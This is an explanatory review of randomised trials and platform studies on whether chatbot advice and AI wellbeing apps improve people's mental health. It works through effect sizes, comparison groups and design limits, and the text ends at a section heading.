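The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested whether people follow a chatbot's personal advice and whether doing so makes them feel better. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 adults. A version from August 2026 covers 6,474 people and adds two models, Llama 3.3 70B and the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The wellbeing results were similar for all three models, according to a Japanese summary, *AIに人生相談した結果？* (ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 2026).

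### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

In July 2025 the researchers recruited a sample broadly representative of adults in the UK. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or felt thwarted at work. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups.

In eight of the groups, people spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o. These groups covered every combination of three differences in the system prompt (2 × 2 × 2 = 8):

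- On safety, the prompt either told the model briefly to keep the user safe or gave it a long list of rules, such as checking whether a suggestion might be unsuitable for that person.
- On the kind of advice, it either let the model advise as a good friend would or asked for specific steps, such as building a habit.
- On personalisation, it either included the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers or left them out.

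The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Participants in all groups answered questions about their wellbeing before and straight after the conversation, and about 95% answered them again two to three weeks later.

### Most people said they acted on the advice

At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The paper describes this as a 27% increase, which is a relative figure:

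75.6 − 59.5 = 16.1 percentage points

16.1 / 59.5 = 0.27, or 27%

For every 100 people, about 16 more followed the advice when it concerned a personal problem than when it concerned a hobby (95% interval: 10 to 22). They also had more advice to follow, because GPT-4o made suggestions in roughly four out of ten messages when the subject was a hobby and more often when it was a problem.

Nobody checked what participants had done. Some may have misremembered or wanted to seem cooperative, and a woman who already planned to ring her sister could truthfully say she had followed advice to do so. The 75.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people changed their behaviour because of GPT-4o. But people were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, so they were probably not just reporting things they had already planned.

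Luettgau and colleagues found that most participants followed the advice even when more was at stake. They measured the severity of each problem by combining the participant's own rating with an automated grader's. People followed advice most often on problems of intermediate severity, but 62% did so on the most severe ones. Graders also estimated how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the main piece of advice was. The share of people who followed advice did not fall detectably as these stakes rose, and it stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. In the larger version of the study, the share fell slightly as problems became more important but still averaged 64% for the most severe.

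The researchers conclude that people may not adjust their reliance on a chatbot to the possible consequences. That worry is reasonable, but acting on advice about a serious problem is a mistake only if the advice is bad. The trial also did not randomize the stakes, so GPT-4o may have suggested drastic steps mainly to people who were already inclined to take them. Most of the issues people raised were fairly low-stakes.

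Personalisation was the only one of the three differences in the prompt that clearly affected whether people followed the advice. It raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be negligible. Chatbots that remember hundreds of conversations might have more influence than one that has read a questionnaire. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested a modest version of this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots received summaries of the earlier conversations, some a profile based on a survey, and some neither. Personalisation made some difference to how people sought advice and shared information, but repeated conversations had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close they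 found the chatbot.

### Wellbeing after the conversation and weeks later

Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining about ten questionnaires on mood, symptoms, work and social life into a single score. The table gives differences in how much this score changed from its starting point, in units of roughly one standard deviation, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Just after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
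|---|---|---|
| Advice groups against hobby group | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice against hobby group | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followers against non-followers, advice groups | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followers against non-followers, hobby group | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

The first figure is easy to misread. The paper's abstract states that advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, but its discussion describes a temporary boost from both kinds of conversation. Both can be true, because the −0.09 is relative to the hobby group. Suppose the average score rose by 0.15 after conversations about hobbies and by 0.06 after conversations about problems. Both groups would feel better than when they sat down, but the difference between them would be

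0.06 − 0.15 = −0.09

This would be expected if talking to GPT-4o is pleasant and 20 minutes spent thinking about a bad manager are less pleasant than 20 minutes spent on gardening. It doesn't necessarily mean the advice was poor.

By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared. The upper end of the interval is 0.04 standard deviations, so any lasting advantage over the hobby group is unlikely to be larger than that. An advantage of that size would be less than one point on the 100-point WHO-5 if the standard deviation were 20 points.

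Personalised advice led to slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up than advice without personal details, by 0.05, but it did no better than talking about a hobby. When participants rated whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better, the advice groups were no more positive than the hobby group. About 6–8% of people in every group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so there was no sign that advice harmed a minority while the average stayed flat.

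A score this broad could miss a narrow benefit. Someone who took her phone out of the bedroom might fall asleep half an hour sooner, but this would affect only a few of the 90 questions behind the score. Three weeks is also too short to judge the results of many decisions. The woman with the job offer, for example, might still be settling into her new home.

### Why followers' gains don't show that the advice worked

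In the advice groups, people who said they had followed the advice gained 0.11 more by the follow-up than people who said they had not. But since participants chose whether to follow it, the gap could have appeared even if the advice had no effect.

Suppose, for example, that a study has 200 participants. Half are already improving, perhaps because a stressful project is ending, and their wellbeing will rise by 0.28 whatever the chatbot tells them. The wellbeing of the other half will not change. People whose lives are improving have more energy to try things, so 90 of the first 100 follow the advice, compared with only 60 of the other 100.

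Followers' average gain = (90 × 0.28) / 150 = 0.17

Non-followers' average gain = (10 × 0.28) / 50 = 0.06

Three-quarters of these people followed the advice, and the gap is 0.11, much as in the trial, even though the advice had no effect on anyone.

The hobby group gives more reason for doubt, because people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also gained more than those who did not. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or those who report following advice may also tend to report feeling better, for instance because they believe the researchers hope to hear it. Luettgau and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their data cannot distinguish between them.

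The randomised comparison does not rule out a real benefit from following advice either. Suppose that acting on a suggestion, whatever its subject, did raise wellbeing by 0.11. The advice groups had about 16 more followers per 100 people, which would raise their average by only

0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02

That is too small for the trial to detect. A better test would send reminders to a random half of participants and compare everyone who got them with everyone who did not, whether or not they followed the advice. It would need many thousands of people, since reminders that led an extra 15 in 100 people to follow the advice would also move the average by less than 0.02.

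### Filtered replies and a single session

A filter checked every GPT-4o reply before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o rewrote any reply the filter flagged. The filter was a small model that the researchers trained on thousands of pieces of advice, which doctors, therapists, career coaches and relationship counsellors had graded for harm.

The researchers read the flagged replies afterwards and judged 0.09% of all GPT-4o's replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. In the larger version, the figures were 0.33% of replies and 73 of 6,474 people. The long list of safety rules did not detectably reduce the number of harmful replies.

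These rates are low, but they count only the harmful replies that the filter caught. The experts also often disagreed about what was harmful. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the paper's estimate, GPT-4o had 800 million users at the time. If each had one such conversation, a rate of about 1% could have exposed nearly 8 million people to a harmful reply. The trial was too small to show much about what would happen to them.

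The study also tested only one conversation, and its participants were not chosen for being unwell. Few people would expect a single 20-minute meeting with a counsellor to raise their wellbeing three weeks later, so the lack of a lasting gain is not a failing particular to chatbots. The most alarming reports concern vulnerable people who used chatbots heavily, which the researchers did not try to reproduce for ethical reasons. Longer use does not seem to guarantee a benefit, since *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found no discernible one after four weeks. Chatbots built around particular exercises may do better. *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning In Life* (Schoene, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from four of them.

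### Talking to a chatbot or writing in a journal

An earlier experiment seems at first to contradict the trial. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to reflect on subjects such as gratitude, guilt and a time when they felt very low. Of these participants, 334 had three conversations with GPT-4, each lasting about five minutes, and another 193 wrote journal entries, spending about a minute on each. After every conversation or entry, participants rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

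On nine of the twelve topics that both groups covered, people were happier after talking to GPT-4 than after journaling, and the difference was greatest for the most painful topics. The researchers attributed this to the tone of the conversations. GPT-4 tended to match each person's tone while staying somewhat more positive, and on painful topics people's own messages became more positive as the conversation went on.

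They tested this idea by having a model score the tone of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). They compared a person's first message with a neutral 5, and later messages with the first. In their regression, each point of difference in the first message went with 2.20 points of happiness, and each point in the last message with 0.97. Take someone who starts writing about an old hurt at 2 and, after talking to GPT-4, finishes at 6. Leaving aside the messages in between, which had a smaller and less certain weight, the predicted effects on happiness are:

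Journal entry: 2.20 × (2 − 5) = −6.6

Conversation: 2.20 × (2 − 5) + 0.97 × (6 − 2) = −2.7

Someone writing in a journal gets no reply, so nothing offsets the gloomy start. This explanation fits the data, but it doesn't show that a more positive tone made people happier. People who are starting to feel better may write more cheerfully.

The comparison is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The researchers randomised the subjects people discussed, but they describe the two groups as separate samples and don't mention randomly assigning people to them. The chatbot group was older (45 on average, against 37) and had a smaller share of women (43% against 62%). The pattern across subjects held after adjusting for age, sex, education and depression. People's first messages to GPT-4 also closely resembled the journal entries in length and tone, which suggests that the groups started in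 a similar frame of mind.

The difference in time is harder to dismiss. A person who rates her happiness after writing about a betrayal for one minute is still thinking about it, whereas someone who has talked for five minutes has had time to move on. Five minutes of journaling would have been a fairer comparison. Heffner and colleagues also ended the experiment that day, so their results don't show whether the conversations did any lasting good.

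Its findings are compatible with the Institute's because the two studies made different comparisons. Heffner and colleagues found that people discussing the same subject felt better when a chatbot replied than when it didn't. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, everyone used a chatbot, and people felt better when the subject was a hobby. A chatbot may well make a painful subject easier to talk about without making it as enjoyable as a hobby.

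### Choosing what to compare advice with

Luettgau and colleagues chose hobby conversations as the comparison because a friendly exchange with a chatbot can lift people's mood whatever the topic. If they had compared advice with doing nothing, they could not have separated the effect of help with a problem from the pleasure of a chat. But this meant that every group used a chatbot, so the end of the paper's title, "it does not improve their well-being", is a broader claim than the comparison supports. The trial directly shows that advice had no detectable lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies.

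It is unlikely that both conversations did equal and lasting good, because average wellbeing had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up. The before-and-after comparison is more trustworthy than usual here because the researchers chose the date and people had not come looking for help at a bad time.

Other studies have used different comparison groups, so their results measure different effects. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, compared women who chatted with GPT-4 for an hour to women who spent an hour with a supportive listener and women on a waiting list. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group chatted with a companion app while the control group played word games such as Wordle.

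| What the comparison group did | What a difference in outcome would show |
|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot about a hobby | Whether discussing a problem helps more than a casual chat |
| Talked to a supportive listener | Whether GPT-4 offers more than a sympathetic hearing |
| Waited | Whether a conversation now is better than none yet |
| Played word games | Whether a companion chatbot is better than another pastime |
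| Wrote in a journal | Whether getting replies is better than writing alone |

Studies of advice would benefit from a comparison group that discusses the same problems with a chatbot told to listen without advising. Any difference between the groups would then come from the advice and not from dwelling on a problem.

Whether a chatbot seems to help can also depend on which outcome is measured. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a University of British Columbia trial with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, they texted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, so measured by mood alone, Sam would have looked helpful. But at the end of the two weeks, only the students who had texted each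 other were less lonely than before. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that these students had an advantage because each pair had met briefly in the laboratory. That doesn't explain why the students who texted Sam ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal.

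## Do chatbots built to improve wellbeing succeed?

The trial of GPT-4o's personal advice tested a single 20-minute conversation, but several companies and universities have built products that people use for weeks.

A student who opens ChatGPT after a bad day has to work out what to ask for and remember to come back. In a wellbeing app, the designers have settled much of this in advance. Flourish, launched in 2024, ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when researchers tested it. Its makers added these features:

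- Psychologists wrote prompts that steer its chatbot, Sunnie, towards methods with research behind them, such as savouring good news or looking at a setback in another way.
- Sunnie recommends set exercises, such as listing three good things or paying someone a compliment.
- Notifications, badges and streaks encourage users to return.
- Sunnie draws on earlier conversations, and users get a weekly summary of their moods.
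- Software scans messages for signs of a crisis, shows helpline details and alerts human reviewers.

### Six weeks with Flourish

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report a preregistered trial with 486 undergraduates at two American universities and a community college. In autumn 2024 they randomly assigned students either to use Flourish at least two days a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The table shows the change in each group's average score. The last column divides the difference between the two changes by the standard deviation at the start.

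| Outcome (range of scores) | Flourish | Waiting list | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings (0–36) | +0.45 | −1.27 | 0.26 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | −0.24 | −1.74 | 0.25 |
| Resilience (6–30) | +0.64 | −0.31 | 0.21 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | +0.47 | +0.07 | 0.19 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | −0.48 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | +0.33 | −0.63 | 0.15 |
| Closeness to the university (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.14 |
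| Negative feelings (0–36) | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.01 |

The paper gives a larger effect on positive feelings, 0.33, because it compares the groups at week six without subtracting the Flourish group's slightly higher scores at the start. The first six effects in the table were statistically significant. The trial found no significant effect on closeness to the university, negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability.

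These effects are small. The difference in loneliness is equivalent to about 28 in every 100 students moving one of their three answers by one step. The evidence for each effect is also fairly weak. If the app did nothing, a result as large as each of the six would still occur by chance about 2–4% of the time, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight outcomes. All eight outcomes favour the app, which is some evidence of a benefit, but the measures overlap, so they aren't independent evidence.

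Most of the difference in positive feelings arose because the scores of students on the waiting list fell during the term, while Flourish users' scores barely changed. Cachia and colleagues call this buffering, meaning that the app protected students from a decline. That would be a real benefit, but a study without a comparison group would not have detected it.

Only 43% of students reported meeting the two-day minimum for using the app throughout the trial. The analysis included all students regardless of use, so it estimates the effect of offering them the app. Regular use might have a larger effect.

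Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third author, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who recruited the students and collected the data, declared no conflicts of interest. The team has published its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

### Therabot and people with clinical symptoms

Most Flourish users were not seeking treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025), the first prominent trial of a generative therapy chatbot, recruited people with more serious problems. It tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth laboratory had been developing since 2019. The developers used expert-written dialogues between therapists and patients, based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to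 notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

The 210 adults in the Therabot trial had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Like the Flourish trial, it used a waiting list for comparison, but Therabot's users received a daily prompt for four weeks and could continue without prompts for another four. At both four and eight weeks, symptoms had fallen further in all three clinical groups than among their counterparts on the waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives an average fall of 51% for depression. That figure compares users with their own starting scores, so it includes any improvement they would have made on the waiting list.

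On average, participants sent Therabot 260 messages and spent about six hours using it. They rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, warned that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

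### Why a waiting list is easy to beat

Suppose people with depression use a therapy chatbot for eight weeks, and their average PHQ-9 score falls by 4 points. Their score would have fallen by one point without the chatbot, because people tend to join trials when they feel unusually bad. Another two points come from their expectation that they will improve and from setting aside time each week to look after themselves. The last point comes from the therapy exercises.

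People on a waiting list get only the first point. People who join a weekly walking group get the first three. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the same chatbot has two quite different effects:

Against the waiting list: (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6

Against the walking group: (4 − 3) / 5 = 0.2

Both figures are correct. The first matters to someone who would otherwise get no help, and the second to someone choosing between the chatbot and the walking group.

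Waiting for an app can also change people's answers, because someone who expects to receive it soon may put off looking for other help. Those who already have it may feel that they ought to be improving, and the Flourish researchers had introduced theirs to students as "science-based". Questionnaires can't distinguish answers influenced by that feeling from a real change in mood. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out this influence.

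### Trials against a workbook, ChatGPT and group therapy

A trial of the Limbic Care app used a more demanding comparison. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomly assigned 540 Americans with raised anxiety or depression scores to the app or to a digital workbook. Both contained the same CBT course, but app users worked through it by talking to a chatbot. Some of the researchers work for Limbic, which makes the app.

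Over six weeks, people spent an average of 61 minutes with the app and 16 minutes with the workbook. Average depression scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Average anxiety scores fell by 2.46 points with the app and 3.13 with the workbook. In the study's analysis, the data were about six times as likely if the two were equally effective as if one was better.

Sixteen minutes of reading probably didn't cause most of the workbook group's improvement, though about a tenth of the group printed the workbook and may have read it for longer. People needed raised scores to enter the trial, and unusually high scores tend to fall by the next measurement whatever people do in between. Without the workbook group for comparison, many readers would have taken the improvement of 0.65 standard deviations in Limbic Care users' depression scores as evidence that the treatment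 worked.

Anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided sessions, which resemble a meeting with a therapist, than among others. These people may have been more motivated to begin with, so McFadyen and colleagues treat the benefit of guided sessions as a hypothesis to test.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers asked 44 people to complete nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, in which people set goals and look for small steps towards them. Another 60 had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. A third group of 43 did neither, and the researchers told them not to use any chatbot for psychological help until the trial ended.

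| Measure | ChatMind against no chatbot | ChatGPT against no chatbot | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.39) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.37 (−0.83 to 0.08) | −0.27 (−0.70 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.32) |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

ChatMind and ChatGPT each reduced depression scores on the PHQ-9 by about 2.5 points compared with no chatbot, less than the 3.3 points that the paper treats as the smallest difference patients would notice. Neither had a significant effect on a second depression questionnaire or on the wellbeing scale. ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT, but the 95% intervals are wide enough that either could have a moderate advantage. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey. The researchers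 recruited some participants through another wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company, so the sample may have been unusually favourable towards such products.

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 995 distressed students in Israel had 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, a waiting list or a conversational AI platform called Kai. It reports that Kai improved anxiety, depression, wellbeing and life satisfaction. Anxiety fell by 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy, and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*.

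Those two figures are nearly the same, so the group therapy that Kai outperformed on anxiety did no better than waiting. Depression improved about as much with Kai as with group therapy. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the trial found no significant differences in symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai's developer, according to ConsultantLive.

### Pooled results

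Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, also find the clearest benefits when chatbots are compared with weak alternatives. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated student trials by comparison group. Compared with waiting lists and other weak alternatives, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations (three comparisons) and anxiety by 0.44 (four comparisons).

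Only two trials in that analysis compared one chatbot with another. Both tested MYLO, a scripted problem-solving program, against ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, and found no reliable advantage for MYLO. The estimates were very imprecise, and MYLO is not a language model, so the results don't show whether newer systems built to improve wellbeing would do better than other chatbots.

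Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 trials of generative chatbots and found an average benefit, with an effect size of 0.30. The results varied so much that the effect in a new, similar trial could plausibly range from −0.85, a large harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. They rated none of the trials as having a low risk of bias. They found no significant difference between trials with active and passive comparison groups, but they counted routine care as an active comparison and excluded trials whose comparison group used a chatbot.

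An earlier review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (2023), estimated the benefit for psychological distress at 0.7 overall and 1.24 for generative chatbots. The later estimate is much smaller, although the two reviews did not cover the same outcomes.

Results for particular symptoms are inconsistent too. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials and found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 but had almost no effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots chose from prepared replies. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked at language models separately and estimated their effect on depression at 0.41, with an interval from −0.73 to 1.55.

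### Which part of the product helps?

Mental-health experts interviewed for *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) wanted developers to name a product's "active ingredients", the mechanisms by which it helps. They distinguished products shown to work as a whole from products that deliver a proven ingredient but haven't been tested in a trial themselves. A trial that compares users with people on a waiting list can show that a product works as a whole, but it can't identify which ingredient helps, because the people waiting receive no part of the product.

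The two trials with closer comparisons rule out more:

| Part of the product | Limbic Care against workbook | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy method | Both groups | ChatMind only |
| Structured exercises or sessions | Both groups | ChatMind only |
| Conversation with a model | Limbic Care only | Both groups |
| Crisis detection | Limbic Care only | Both groups |
| Encouragement to return each week | Both groups | Both groups |

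Neither trial found that the features only one group received reduced symptoms further. Encouragement to return could have helped participants in every group, but neither trial was designed in a way that could detect this effect. In the ChatMind trial, the researchers emailed participants twice a week and asked the ChatGPT users to confirm each week that they had held their conversations. Ordinary ChatGPT users get no such supervision, so the trial tested something closer to a supervised course than to everyday use.

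In *Safety and User Experience*, researchers randomly assigned 160 people to one of two versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot, one with generative elements and one that followed fixed rules, so any difference between the groups would come from the generated text. Crisis detection needs a different kind of test because it exists to prevent rare disasters, which hardly affect the average mood of a few hundred people.

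Repeated conversations with a chatbot may help by letting people adapt advice that doesn't suit them. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (Shah, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) studied 38 students who used a goal-setting coach for a week. The coach kept a record of earlier conversations and could return to old goals. Thirty students accepted at least one suggestion unchanged, and thirty revised or rejected at least one, including a student who found a 9 p.m. deadline too stressful. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure wellbeing, so it can't show whether these exchanges made the students happier.

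### Knowledge inside a product

Flourish and the 20-minute advice trial used the same kind of model, but only the Flourish trial found a benefit weeks later. Their different comparison groups could account for much of this gap. The advice trial compared its users with people who also talked to GPT-4o, while the Flourish trial compared its users with people who had only their usual support. The two results therefore don't establish that GPT-4o's knowledge starts to help once designers organise it into a course.

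The better-controlled trials suggest that ordinary chatbots were not held back by a lack of specialised knowledge. Talking about problems with ChatGPT seemed to ease depression over three weeks, and adding a therapy method had no detectable further benefit. In the Limbic trial, the workbook already contained the specialised knowledge. Presenting it through a language model led people to spend nearly four times as long on the course but did not reduce their symptoms further. An hour over six weeks may be too little for that extra time to matter. Therabot's users spent about six hours, but no one has compared using Therabot with spending the same amount of time on another activity.

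For someone who would otherwise get no help, the waiting-list results give modest grounds for trying such a product. A university deciding what to offer its students should give more weight to the comparison with the workbook, which costs almost nothing to hand out. Limbic Care's clearest advantage is that people keep using it. By the sixth week, its users were still opening the app about once a week, while the workbook group opened theirs about once every five weeks.

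## What did OpenAI and MIT find about emotional use of ChatGPT?

People used Limbic Care for longer than they did a workbook, which is an advantage if the time does them good. But heavy use of a chatbot can mean that someone depends on it or has nobody else to talk to. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of affective use, which means using a chatbot for emotional purposes or expressing feelings towards it. In one, OpenAI's staff analysed real ChatGPT conversations. The other was a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people.

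The studies are easy to confuse because they came out together and have the same eleven authors, four of whom worked at OpenAI. The platform study describes how people chose to use ChatGPT but can't show how this affected them, while the trial can show effects only of what the researchers assigned.

### How the classifiers worked

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 automated classifiers that OpenAI used to analyze users' private conversations without having staff read them. Each classifier is a prompt containing a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. A language model answers yes, no or unsure.

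Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence or concerns about self-esteem. The other 20 look for more specific cues. Twelve of these examine the user's messages, six examine the chatbot's, and two examine a message together with its reply. A specific classifier runs only if a related broad one has flagged the conversation.

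Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he hasn't spoken to anyone all weekend and is glad he can talk to it. The broad classifier for loneliness would probably flag the conversation. Specific classifiers would then check whether he was using the chatbot for company and whether he spoke to it affectionately. If he had only asked for a pasta recipe, probably none of the five broad classifiers would flag the conversation, and the analysis would stop there.

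The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and they warn that some classifications will be wrong. The classifiers also can't determine what a remark means to the person who makes it, such as whether "You're a great friend" is meant jokingly, politely or sincerely. But the classifications did fit what users reported about themselves. Among about 400 heavy users who also completed a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

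### What the different totals count

Published descriptions of the platform study give totals of 3 million, 4 million and about 40 million conversations or interactions. The study's main figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 3 million | Conversations that the classifiers analysed |
| About 36 million | Answers that the classifiers gave |
| Nearly 40 million | "Interactions", according to OpenAI's announcement |
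| 398,707 | Text and voice conversations in a separate preliminary analysis |
| 4,076 | Survey responses |
| About 6,000 | Heavy voice users whose conversations the researchers examined most closely |

The first two figures fit together:

36 million / 3 million = 12 answers per conversation

That is between the minimum of five answers per conversation and the maximum of 25. OpenAI's announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), doesn't define "interactions", but its figure is probably the 36 million answers rounded up. The figure of 4 million conversations matches neither the paper nor the announcement, and may be a loose rounding or a confusion with the roughly 4,000 survey responses.

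### A small group with many emotional conversations

The 3 million conversations all took place in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time, so they were not a random sample of ChatGPT use. The researchers expected this feature to encourage more affective use than typing. They counted people as heavy users if they were among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study, and compared them with a random sample of other voice users.

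Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. But emotional conversations were concentrated among a small share of heavy users. For each classifier, the researchers ranked about 6,000 heavy users, whose conversations were mostly in English, by the share of their conversations that triggered it. On most classifiers, most users were at or near zero, with many below 1%. Only the top tenth, about 600 users, triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. The users in the top tenth could differ from one classifier to another.

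OpenAI concludes that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. The sample probably overstates how common it was on ChatGPT as a whole, because in the preliminary analysis voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 1,000 had relied on it heavily for emotional support, that would have been more than 400,000 people. The data are from late 2024, before OpenAI changed how it trains its models to respond to emotional reliance.

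The survey found only small differences between the two groups. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but most people in both groups did neither. Heavy users also reported slightly more distress when the model's voice or personality changed. People chose whether to answer the survey, which appeared only on ChatGPT's website. It therefore missed people who used ChatGPT only on their phones. They may have included some of the most devoted voice users, because Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

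The researchers also followed the heavy users over three months. For those with at least 14 days of use, about half the group, they fitted a straight line to the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier. Most of these lines were flat or falling, but some users showed a clear rise.

A rising line could mean that the chatbot was drawing someone in, or that the person's marriage was breaking up. Falling lines are hard to interpret too, since people joined the heavy-user group on one of the days they used ChatGPT most. If that day came during a crisis, their conversations would probably have become calmer anyway. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they knew too little about users' lives to explain the changes.

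### The four-week trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants could use it as much as they liked beyond that, and those who finished received $100.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT. One used text only. The other two added Advanced Voice Mode, with a system prompt that made the voice either more engaging than usual or more distant and professional. They also randomly assigned one of three tasks:

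- People with personal tasks received a daily prompt such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory."
- People with non-personal tasks discussed subjects such as budgeting or remote work.
- People with open-ended tasks talked about whatever they liked.

Combining the versions and tasks gave nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the questionnaire covers | Scale | First measured |
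|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feelings of isolation | 1–4 | At the start |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | 0–5 | At the start |
| Emotional dependence | Signs such as intense longing and loss of autonomy | 1–5 | After one week |
| Problematic use | Signs such as preoccupation with ChatGPT and loss of control | 1–5 | After one week |

The trial could have missed any change in the last two measures during the first week, because the researchers had no earlier scores for them. None of the four covers life satisfaction or a sense of purpose. If someone used ChatGPT to prepare for an interview and got a better job, the questionnaires would probably not have recorded that benefit.

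Phang and colleagues report that 61% of the people who joined the trial did not complete it (2,539 joined and 981 finished). These losses could bias the comparisons between groups if people were more likely to leave some groups than others, for example because they disliked the distant voice. They also mean the results describe people willing to keep using an assigned chatbot for a month.

### Effects of the assigned versions and tasks

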